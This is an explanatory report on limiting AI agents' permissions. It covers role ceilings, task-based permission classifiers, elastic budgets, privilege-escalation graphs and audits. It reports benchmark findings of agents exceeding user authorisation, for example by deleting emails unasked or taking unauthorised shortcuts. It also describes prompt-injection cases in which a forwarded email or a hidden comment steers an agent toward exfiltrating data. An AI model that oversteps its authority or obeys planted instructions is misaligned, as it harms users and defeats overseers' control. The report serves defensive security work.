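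These agents had permission to use all six tools, so they didn't gain any access. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested behavior closer to disobedience, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In an example from its introduction, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and her agent archives and deletes some of them without asking.

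Agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four recent models. The comparison most relevant to Ji and colleagues' assumption used 87 pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a malicious instruction and the other only ordinary pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious instruction and 23.5% of those with only ordinary pressure. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

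*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher rates. Each of its 648 tasks had a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that the agent wasn't authorised to take. Nobody told the agent to take the shortcut, but a tool's results might contain a detail that made it seem like a natural next step. The most capable models took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. Some weaker models took one much less often, partly because they completed fewer tasks.

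None of these figures measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, so their remark that a user can expect trouble in one task out of five is too strong. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test. People who audited 20 of its tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%, although models finished about 86% of the analysed tasks at least once without overstepping. Results also depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs in Cao and colleagues' test but chose high-privilege tools in fewer than 10% of tasks in Yang and colleagues'.

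The benchmarks show that agents can take harmful actions without an attacker, which weakens the case for SEAgent more than the case for roles and boundaries. A role without permission to delete email would have protected the user's inbox whatever the agent's reason for deleting. Zhang and colleagues deliberately allowed such actions in their tests, so the results describe how agents behave when nothing stops them.

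Consulting the user may also help. Agents that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user always answered and never approved anything improper. A real person handling hundreds of requests in a morning might be less reliable.

### When harmless permissions combine

Ben's permission to create roles doesn't mention any files, but he can use it to grant access to them. Parisel argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (July 2026) that lists of permissions miss this kind of power in agents too, and that permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together.

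Suppose the company adds a review agent that approves deletions of small files so that Chen doesn't have to. It can read the clean-up agent's list of proposed deletions and mark entries as approved, but it can't open or delete any file. The review agent decides which small files are deleted, even though it looks like the weakest agent in the company on a permission list.

The clean-up agent writes the list and gives a reason for each deletion, so it can influence the review agent's decision on its own requests, even without malicious intent. For example, if it mistakes a finished report for a temporary file and describes it that way, the review agent may well believe it. Someone who reviewed the two agents separately could miss this problem and approve both.

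Parisel proposes measuring an agent's "autonomy", which includes what the agents it can influence are able to do. The method has four parts:

- **Distance.** The organisation's resources form a tree. For two different resources, the distance is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the lowest level that contains both. F runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. Two sensitive resources in different divisions are therefore far apart.
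- **Influence.** Agent U can influence agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if they can exchange messages. The method counts this only if the greatest distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold, θ.
- **Effective autonomy.** This is everything an agent may do, plus everything that the agents it can influence, directly or through others, may do.
- **Collusion.** The method flags two agents if one can approve access that the other uses and either can influence the other. It also flags influence that connects areas the company wants to keep separate.

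A system meets the standard of least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance, the company has authorised every counted influence, and the collusion test flags nobody.

Parisel proves two things about this method. Lowering θ never removes a collusion warning, and neither does adding agents to the group under review. The distance is also consistent, in the sense that for any three resources x, y and z,

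d(x, y) ≤ max(d(x, z), d(y, z)).

This holds because each step down the tree divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it. So a highly sensitive pair of files in one department never counts as further apart than an ordinary pair from two departments in the same division. Neither proof shows that a passing system is safe or that a flagged combination would cause harm. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that people should review, and demonstrates it on an invented company with ten agents.

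That demonstration also shows how much the warnings depend on the threshold, θ. One agent supplies evidence to another, which approves a release that the first agent wants. The influence between them scores 0.21875, exactly the threshold, so the method flags the pair. But the score comes from the distance between a market-risk report in Finance and a deployment policy in Engineering that the approving agent can also read. If the approving agent lost access to the deployment policy, the score would fall to about 0.055 and the warning would disappear, even though the first agent would still be supplying evidence for the release it wants. Ana could avoid this by setting θ to zero, though she would have more warnings to review.

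The method assumes that somebody has mapped the company's resources, labelled their sensitivity and recorded which approvals allow which actions. If nobody records that the review agent's mark allows a deletion to proceed, the collusion test can't flag it. The method also ignores time and the order of events. It treats any message channel between two agents as influence in both directions. This is cautious, but it could connect most agents in a company that lets them talk freely. Because distance depends only on location, reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart.

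The calculation is manageable. With 300 agents and 50 permitted actions each, a computer would compare at most about 224 million pairs of actions. Keeping the map accurate as teams add agents and tools is probably harder.

Ana can fix the review agent without the whole method by letting it look up each file's location, age and size directly in S3 and having it ignore the clean-up agent's reasons. The clean-up agent would still choose which files to propose, but it would no longer supply the evidence. Chen would still have to decide on files whose details don't settle the question.

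## Can permissions follow the task instead of the role?

The clean-up agent has one job, so a role that fits the job fits nearly every task. Suppose the company also gives Chen a general assistant. On Monday he asks it to summarise a contract, on Tuesday to email the auditors, and on Wednesday to find out why a customer's order is late. If the assistant's role covers only summarising the contract, the other two requests fail, but a role that covers all three lets it send email to outsiders while it reads the contract.

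Let N be the permissions a task needs and G the permissions the agent gets. The agent can then have two problems:

- **Excess**, G − N: permissions that the task doesn't need but the agent could misuse.
- **Shortfall**, N − G: permissions that the task needs but the agent lacks, so the task fails or somebody has to step in.

A fixed role usually keeps the shortfall small by allowing a large excess. Several research groups want to work out G separately for each task, which reduces the excess but risks a larger shortfall.

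### The case for and against the fixed role

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that no single set of permissions suits a general-purpose agent. Its example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. The assistant needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

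Companies accept broad roles for employees because changing permissions for every task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this reason doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and work out the required permissions almost immediately.

AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* makes the opposing case, treating an agent like any other application. The code around the model acts under an IAM role, inside a private network, with its calls logged. These controls work the same way whatever the model produces. AWS recommends keeping them and adding a few for agents, such as content filters, human approval and a record of which user started the task. AWS has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the post is for US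 government agencies, many of which have already authorised the services AWS wants them to reuse.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether to trust a program to infer an agent's permissions from a request. AWS's tools can already narrow an agent's permissions for one task, for instance with a session policy, but they don't decide which permissions a new request needs. If the company's agents do twenty known jobs, Ana can write twenty narrow roles. Chen's assistant gets requests that nobody listed in advance, so it either has a broad role or relies on such a program.

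### Noyan's three layers

Noyan tested such a program on 600 requests that staff might give an agent at TechCorp, an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. A language model generated the data from a written company policy, and the labels matched those from an independent expert relabelling almost perfectly.

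An agent gets a permission only if three layers all allow it:

1. **Role ceiling.** Each department has a fixed set of permissions that no task can exceed.
2. **Task classifier.** A model reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. **Prohibited combinations.** If the remaining permissions include a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and sending web requests, a fixed rule removes one of them.

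For the second layer, Noyan used RoBERTa-large, a small language model that classifies text instead of writing it. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip, and kept the other 100 for testing. The test compared the labels with the permissions each layer would grant, and no agent carried out any of the tasks.

### What the exposure figure counts

Noyan gave each permission a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk. Four permissions have weight 3, eight have weight 2 and three have weight 1, so an agent with all fifteen has an exposure of

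(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31.

The share of exposure that a layer removes is

(31 − the weight of the permissions left) ÷ 31.

Suppose Chen's request needs two permissions, one of weight 3 and one of weight 2:

| What the assistant gets | Weight left | Exposure removed | Can it do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen permissions | 31 | 0% | Yes |
| The two it needs and another of weight 2 | 7 | 77.4% | Yes |
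| Exactly the two it needs | 5 | 83.9% | Yes |
| Only the needed one of weight 2 | 2 | 93.5% | No |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | No |

The measure counts every removal as a gain, including removals that stop the task. A high score therefore means little without the share of tasks that lost something they needed. On the 100 test requests, Noyan's layers did as follows:

| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
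|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points. The whole gain came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission the task needed.

The 84.4% is also close to the maximum possible. The classifier alone left permissions with an average weight of 4.89, of which Noyan counted 0.53 as unneeded. The tasks therefore needed an average weight of at least 4.36, so a perfect classifier could have removed at most about 86% of the exposure. The score is high mostly because a typical request needs few of the fifteen permissions.

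Noyan attributes the gap between 27.9% and 84.4% to using roles instead of tasks. That is fair for the roles in the study, but each of them covers a whole department. Engineering's ceiling has a weight of 26 out of 31, so it hardly limits anything. A company that gave each kind of agent its own role would probably close part of the gap without a classifier, but the study doesn't measure how much.

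### The cost of refusing too much

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using the classifier to block tasks. The classifier had to deny a needed permission to fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. The recommended version had a precision of 0.915 but denied a needed permission to 21% of tasks. The test had only 100 requests, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (about 14% to 30%) is above the 10% limit.

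None of the six settings that Noyan tried met both conditions. The strictest setting raised precision to 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a permission they needed. The loosest lowered that share to 16%, but precision fell to 0.832.

The settings differ in how confident the classifier must be before it grants a permission. The recommended setting uses a threshold of 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of t would be right when an unneeded permission is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a missing one. That ratio is four for a threshold of 0.8 and two-thirds for 0.4. Noyan doesn't justify the thresholds this way, but the calculation would help Ana choose her own. If she could lose a customer because the assistant lacked permission to check an order, four to one may be too strict.

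Noyan also gave the job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, with six examples in its prompt instead of training. With thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the two compared as follows:

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that lost a needed permission | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks that got an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Average weight of unneeded permissions | 0.63 | 1.12 |
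| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| F1 score (combines precision with the share of needed permissions granted) | 0.881 | 0.886 |

The F1 scores are nearly equal, but the two models make different mistakes. Haiku would frustrate Chen less but leave more permissions for an attacker to use. It also fails Noyan's standard. In its loosest setting, 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission, but its precision was only 0.697.

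Noyan concludes that the classifier doesn't need to become more capable as agents do, because it reads the user's request and doesn't judge the agent's behaviour. This is plausible, but the comparison shows only that a small model trained on 500 examples from this company roughly matched a larger model given six examples.

The company also has to decide what happens after a refusal. If Chen's department gives its assistants 200 tasks a day and 23% of them lack a permission, somebody receives 46 requests for more access. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But if Chen approves nearly everything, the assistant soon regains much of the access the classifier removed.

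Noyan suggests two ways to reduce the shortfall. One is to take some decisions away from the classifier. In a hypothetical version where a fixed list of approved cases decided when an agent could send external email, the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%. The other is to split broad permissions. The permission to read a database, which covers both harmless and confidential tables, accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan thinks finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier, but hasn't tested them. They would also give the classifier more decisions to get wrong.

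Ana could also run the classifier without letting it block anything. It would log the permissions it would have refused, and she could compare the log with the permissions each task used. This would show how often the classifier is wrong about real requests before anyone depends on it, but it wouldn't protect the company in the meantime.

### Prohibited pairs and poisoned requests

The third layer has three rules. The first stops an agent that can read a database from sending web requests, and the second stops it from sending external email. The third stops an agent that can read uploaded files from sending web requests. A department is exempt from either of the first two rules if its written duties require the combination that rule forbids.

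These rules had no effect when applied after the classifier, because it never granted a prohibited pair to a department that lacked an exemption. When Noyan removed the exemptions from the two database rules, the rules applied to 7 of the 100 tasks, and in 6 of those they removed a permission that the classifier had correctly granted.

The rules did more when Noyan assumed that somebody had bypassed the classifier and the agent had its department's whole ceiling:

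| Department | Weight of the ceiling | Weight after the rules | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 | 23 | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 22 | 19 | 31.1% |
| Security | 26 | 23 | 22.2% |

The rules had no effect in the other three departments. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a prohibited pair but were denied it because the department's ceiling also contained the other. Noyan suggests refusing a permission only when the agent tries to use it after using the other one in the pair. In principle, this would have avoided blocking 56 of the 57 tasks, but Noyan hasn't built it.

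The classifier's main weakness is that it treats all the text in a request as trustworthy. If Chen types his request himself, the classifier sets the permissions before the agent opens anything, so instructions hidden in a file can't change them later. But if he forwards a supplier's email and writes "please deal with this", the email becomes part of the request. If the email mentions a database lookup and a reply to an outside address, the classifier may grant permission for both. Noyan accepts that a poisoned task description would make the classifier grant too much.

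In that case, the role ceiling matters far more than you would expect from its 0.2 points. The classifier's choice of permissions can vary, but whatever the email contains, an agent in Legal and Compliance can't get permissions with a combined weight above 16. If Ana relied on the average score and dropped the ceiling, one persuasive email could give the assistant all fifteen permissions.

All 600 requests in Noyan's study were legitimate, so the results don't show how the system performs under attack. The figures are also hard to apply elsewhere, because one person built the system and wrote the prohibitions by hand, and the classifier was trained and tested on requests from the same six departments, so its performance on a new department is unknown. Real requests may also be vaguer than generated ones. "Find out why the order is late" doesn't name the systems involved, so the assistant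 may learn only halfway through that it needs the shipping database.

### Where other systems draw the line

Noyan's classifier limits kinds of access for the length of a task. Other research systems set the limit at different points:

| System | What it limits | When it sets or changes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTRIM | The tools available to the agent | At each step |
| MiniScope | The OAuth permissions the agent may use | For each task |
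| CapScope | What a coding agent may read, write and run | Before the agent reads the repository |
| Progent | Tool calls, through written policies | It narrows automatically and widens only with approval |
| PAuth | Each operation and its exact values | When the user submits the task |

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, describe the first two systems and Progent as enforcing least privilege outside the model. An agent that decides to break the rules therefore still can't make a blocked call. But when these systems leave several tools available, the agent can choose a more powerful one than it needs.

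MiniScope uses the fact that one OAuth scope can include another, as a scope for reading all files includes reading one folder. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), this doesn't settle every choice, so MiniScope assigns weights and uses integer programming, an optimisation method, to choose among the options. For example, Chen's assistant might be able to find a meeting date in either his calendar or his email. Neither permission includes the other, so there may be no single least-privileged answer until somebody decides that reading email is worse.

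CapScope's defense against planted text resembles Noyan's. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) explains that the program running the agent predicts what the task needs and uses that prediction to set a ceiling on authority before any repository text or tool output is available. The program then checks each tool call before the call runs. When the agent passes work to a sub-agent, it proposes how much authority to hand over, and that share must come from within the ceiling. This applies the rule that authority should never grow along a chain of delegation.

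A company can also avoid prediction. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), each task came with a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources that the model couldn't write or extend. This would suit Ana's twenty known jobs, but not Chen's unpredictable requests.

PAuth draws the tightest line of the five. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, object that an OAuth scope can allow bank transfers but can't limit them to the $100 that the user wants to send to Bob. A newer OAuth extension lets a permission carry such values, but each call then needs its own permission. Some values also aren't known in advance. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her balance at Citi from her account at Chase. PAuth would handle it roughly like this:

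1. The user checks the request and submits it to both banks.
2. Each bank's language model translates the request into the calls that the bank should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record that shows where the figure came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and includes the record. Chase checks the signature and the arithmetic, and makes the payment.

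If a hijacked agent asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would ask the user first. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Forty-four of the tasks needed at least three tool calls, so asking the user to approve each call would have been tedious.

Sharma and colleagues' perfect score deserves some caution because they built the benchmark themselves, and especially because they assume that the request is unambiguous, that the user checks it carefully, and that each server's language model translates it correctly. "Pay a quarter of my balance" is unambiguous, but "Delete the temporary files" may not be, since the clean-up agent's difficulty is deciding which files are temporary. Every service also has to adopt the system and receive the request, so Chase learns that the user has an account at Citi.

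Sharma and colleagues don't present PAuth as a replacement for ordinary access controls. A company might cap an agent's payments at $500, but if the user asks it to pay $100, it shouldn't pay $499. A role can set the cap for every task, while a task permission limits the agent to what the user requested in this one. Since they do different jobs, having to choose between them is partly a false choice.

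### Elastic permissions

The systems above mostly predict what a task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would instead let the agent start with very little and obtain more as it works, at a price. They call this elastic least privilege. It resembles just-in-time elevation for people, with a budget added. An agent has:

- a small **baseline** of permissions that it always holds,
- an **envelope**, set by its owner, of permissions it may request,
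- a **ceiling** of combinations it may never hold, and
- a **budget** that pays for anything above the baseline and refills over time.

Each extra permission is a lease that expires. In the paper's example, the agent can hold permission to read for up to 60 minutes and permission to write for up to 20. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ),

where w is the power of each extra permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and h is a surcharge that starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

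The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, holding sensitive data and being able to change or send things outside, all in the same session. With one of the three, s is 1.5; with two, it is 3. The system always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower s, because the agent may retain what it read.

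Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline includes public comments, which are untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a way to send data out, raising the total to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then asks for write access. With the surcharge, it uses 14 units a minute for another six minutes, then returns both permissions. The task uses 93 units in total. Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

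In the second example, an attacker hides an instruction in a public comment, telling the agent to copy the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute and gets eight. The ceiling then blocks it from writing to a public repository, and the budget runs out about 18 minutes after the first request. The owner sees one question about 22 more repositories, which should look odd for a task of summarising comments.

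Both examples come from a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues picked to make the behaviour visible. The paper reports no experiments with real agents, but it proves a limit on total access. With a budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can use at most 600 + (5 × 60) = 900 units in any hour unless its owner adds more, whatever an attacker tells it to do. The limit holds only if every credential passes through the system that issues the leases. If the agent finds a stored password in a shell, the budget doesn't count it. Since a secret can leak in seconds, the ceiling protects private code better than the budget does.

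### Do agents use less privilege when they can see it?

Parkinson and colleagues want the prices to ration access and also to encourage the agent, which would see them, to choose cheaper tools. It is uncertain whether agents would do so, because they often chose over-privileged tools in tests by Yang and colleagues.

General safety training doesn't reliably fix this. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted over-privileged choices worked better, cutting their rate in another Qwen model from 64.9% to 27.0%.

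Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested whether showing the information would help. They gave eight models the tasks from Yang and colleagues, in which each of the three low-privilege tools failed once with a temporary error and worked on the second try. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "write, cost 3/10". Other runs included an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level, or both the label and the instruction. Control runs used an irrelevant label, the tool's response time.

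The results for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, show the pattern:

| What the model saw | Used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Least-privilege instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
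| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate in the first column but hardly changed the rates in the other two. The model tried all three low-privilege tools, got three errors and then used a powerful tool, although a second try would have worked. The instruction did more to prevent this, probably because it told the model to retry.

The first column uses the same measure as Yang and colleagues, which can make an agent look more careful than it is. With nothing added, Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool too early in only 18.0% of tasks, but it eventually used one in 87.3%. The second number is more useful to a company that cares about what the agent finally does.

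With no extra information, the eight models' early use of a high-privilege tool ranged from 1.5% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 63.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But Claude finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That may be what someone in charge of backups wants, but for Chen's late order it means another failed request.

Five of the eight models finished the most tasks without using a high-privilege tool when they had both labels and instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude did better with instructions alone. Adding labels cut the share of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, finished from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because the model started calling tools that didn't exist.

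The main test used labels that separated the two kinds of tool perfectly, which real labels may not do. In a smaller test on two local models, the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, and most of the benefit remained. This is encouraging for a company with imperfect labels, but it also means that a model can follow a wrong label, so an attacker who could edit a tool's description might make a dangerous tool appear to have a low cost.

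Nobody has tested the labels together with an enforced budget, which elastic least privilege requires. Meanwhile, Ana can add labels and an instruction to Chen's assistant with little effort, provided she tests them on the model it uses. If none of his tasks needs a high-privilege tool, she should remove the tool and leave its permissions out of the role.

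## How can an organisation check that the limits hold?

Removing a permission from an assistant's role means the role no longer grants it today, but Ana also wants to know whether the assistant could ever regain it through any series of changes that the system permits. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general method can answer this question for every access-control system. Narrower versions of the question can be answered, and the answers can catch many mistakes.

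### Why no program can check every system

Harrison and colleagues describe a system as a table with a row for each subject (a person or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One of their example commands lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it.

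The table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that didn't have it. By this definition, almost every useful system is unsafe, because someone like Ana can grant access. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the table first. With Ana removed, the organisation can examine which rights Ben, Chen and the agents could gain without her help.

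A program could try every sequence of commands, but commands can create new subjects, so the table can keep growing. If the program has found no leak after a million steps, there might still be one on the next step. The proof shows that no cleverer search always avoids this problem. It uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

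1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. A right that a subject has to itself stands for the symbol on its square. Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that swaps these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
4. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

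No method can always determine whether that last right can appear. If one could, it could also determine whether any given computer program will ever finish, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

Despite this result, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and some restricted classes of system have a general method for doing so. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. They admitted that such systems aren't very realistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes another case from 1976, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the check takes time proportional to the size of the system.

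In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake, repeated in several textbooks, in the proof for single-change systems. The proof ignored commands that delete rights, but deletions can matter because the 1976 definition counts removing a right and later restoring it as a leak. They corrected the proof, and its conclusion still holds. They also think it makes more sense to ask whether anyone can gain a right they lacked at the start.

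One of their examples shows how a short argument can replace an endless search. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants "read" requires the person granting it to have that right already, so nobody can ever get it, however many files and subjects Alice creates.

Ana can reason about her agents in the same way. If only those who can edit policies can grant that power to others, and no agent has it now, then no agent can gain it without help from a person or program that has it. She still has to check which people or programs might provide that help.

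### Testing the permissions in force today

Most practical tools check what the current policies allow, so they don't have to account for endless future changes. Automated policy analysis checks the policies for known faults. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends IAM Access Analyzer, which reports permissions that extend beyond the intended resources. AWS Config can flag policies with administrator access and check compliance with rules that the company writes. Ana could write a rule requiring every role under `agents/` to have `AgentBoundary`. The rule would catch a missing boundary, but not one that was too broad.

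Simulated requests test the limits more directly. A policy simulator works out whether the cloud would allow a request without carrying it out. Its answer can be wrong if it leaves out a relevant policy, so Ana should also send real requests from a test copy of the agent, using dummy files:

| Request from the test copy | Expected result | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file in `work/temp/` | Allowed | The credentials don't work, so the refusals below prove nothing |
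| Delete a file in `backups` | Refused | The agent's access is too broad |
| Overwrite a file in `backups` | Refused | Somebody blocked deletion but forgot about writing |
| Read a dummy secret whose own policy admits the agent's session | Refused | The boundary omits secrets instead of explicitly denying them |
| Remove the agent's boundary | Refused | The agent can edit its own limits |

Ana can run these tests after every policy change. But they cover only the requests she thought of, and an agent can call thousands of operations. AWS also expects companies at the highest of its five maturity levels to run exercises in which people try to impersonate agents and escalate privileges.

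Tests of the agent's own role also miss what it can do through others. For that, Ana needs a graph of her identities, with an arrow from A to B if A can act as B or get B to act for it. Imagine that her account contains these arrows:

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up agent | Report agent | It can send the report agent messages |
| Report agent | `archive-old`, a small program | It can start the program |
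| Ben | `archive-old` | He can edit the program's code |
| `archive-old` | The backup software's role | The program runs under that role |

To check the clean-up agent, she starts with a set that contains only that agent and follows the arrows. The first step adds the report agent, the second adds `archive-old`, and the third adds the backup software's role, which can delete backups. No arrow leads to anything new, so she stops. The clean-up agent might be able to delete a backup, even though it passed every test in the previous table.

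The report agent only needs to read the archive program's results, so Ana removes the agent's permission to start the program. When she repeats the search, it stops at the report agent. A search that starts from Ben still reaches the backup role, and she has to decide whether to trust him with that role.

This search always finishes because the list of identities is fixed. Ben can create new roles, but Ana can represent all of them with one extra identity that has everything `AgentBoundary` allows. (The 1976 proof for single-change systems uses a similar shortcut, replacing many new subjects with one.)

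A path on the graph may not work in practice. If `archive-old` copies files and can't be made to delete them, the path to the backups is harmless. Ana can test this with a dummy backup. A missing arrow is worse, because the search then gives false reassurance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, describes an attacker who compromises a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. A graph that showed agents and people but not their tools wouldn't contain that path.

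### What recorded use leaves out

Ana can also build a role from the agent's past behaviour. IAM Access Analyzer can use the CloudTrail logs to generate a policy that covers what the agent used. This is quicker than guessing, and it can reveal broad permissions the agent has never used.

But the actions an agent has used aren't necessarily the ones it needs. The proposed policy can leave out a permission that the job needs but the agent hasn't used yet, or include one that the agent shouldn't have used.

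The clean-up agent may occasionally have to remove the remains of an interrupted upload, which takes a separate S3 permission. If this happens at random about twice a year, the chance that a 90-day record misses it is e^(−2 × 90/365), or about 61%. Even a full year's record would miss it about 14% of the time. A role without this permission would work until the next interrupted upload, and then somebody would have to fix it in a hurry.

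The opposite fault, a policy that allows too much, is harder to spot because nothing breaks. If a wrong setting makes the agent read `backups` every night, the record contains hundreds of successful reads, and the proposed policy still allows them. An attacker's successful actions would also look like ordinary use. If someone widened the role to clear an access error, which AWS lists as a common mistake, later use can make the change look justified.

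CloudTrail doesn't log file deletions by default, so a policy based on its logs could omit permission to delete files, which is the clean-up agent's job. Ana should start from a written description of that job, compare it with the logs and ask Ben or Chen about every difference.

### Keeping permissions up to date

A role with the right permissions in January may have the wrong ones by June. AWS recommends combining automated checks with human reviews. Software can examine every role daily, but it takes a person to find out whether a permission is obsolete or part of next month's plans, and people can't read hundreds of policies often enough to rely on reviews alone.

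AWS suggests working through the automated findings every week, most serious first, and sending an immediate alert when somebody changes an agent's policy, role or boundary. It recommends quarterly formal reviews on one page and, on another, basing the interval on the agent's risk. The second approach makes more sense for a company with many agents. Ana might schedule monthly reviews of the clean-up agent, because it deletes files, and twice-yearly reviews of an agent that only reads public documents. Microsoft also wants a new approval whenever an agent's workflow changes materially, since a tool that Ben adds tomorrow could otherwise go unchecked until the next scheduled review.

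The review should begin with a list of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. Under its guidance, the organisation would refuse access to any running agent that is not in the registry. The comparison can also reveal registered agents that no longer run but may still have working credentials.

For each remaining agent, the reviewer looks for unused permissions and asks the agent's owner whether any will be needed. "We might need it" is a weak reason to keep a delete permission, particularly if Ana could restore that permission within an hour. She should save the old policy before removing anything, then watch for refused requests. AWS also expects a dated record of the findings, the changes and who signed them off.

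People's access needs to be reviewed too, as AWS's *SEC03-BP04 Reduce permissions continuously* makes clear. Ben, for example, may still have permission to edit agents after moving to another project. Ana shouldn't review her own roles, so the second administrator who confirms changes to them could review them instead.

### Logging who authorised an action

When an agent deletes the wrong file, the company needs to know more than which tool it called. Microsoft lists the fields that an investigator needs, which for one deletion might look like this:

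| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | `cleanup-agent` |
| Role used | `agents/temp-cleaner` |
| Effective scope | Delete in `work/temp/logs/` |
| Action and resource | Delete `work/temp/logs/old.log` |
| On behalf of | Chen |
| Time | 02:14:09 UTC, 7 October 2026 |
| Correlation ID | `run-5531`, also present in the records of the tool call and the storage service |

These fields show whose authority the agent used, but they may not show who authorised the deletion. Chen could have started the job while a colleague approved its list of files. Ana should add the approver's name, the exact request they approved and the version of the policy in force. If the job runs automatically every night, "on behalf of" should be empty, and the log should record the schedule and who created it.

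The Australian Signals Directorate also requires that any authority one agent delegates to another have an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. An investigator can use that record to trace a sub-agent's permission back to the person who first gave it.

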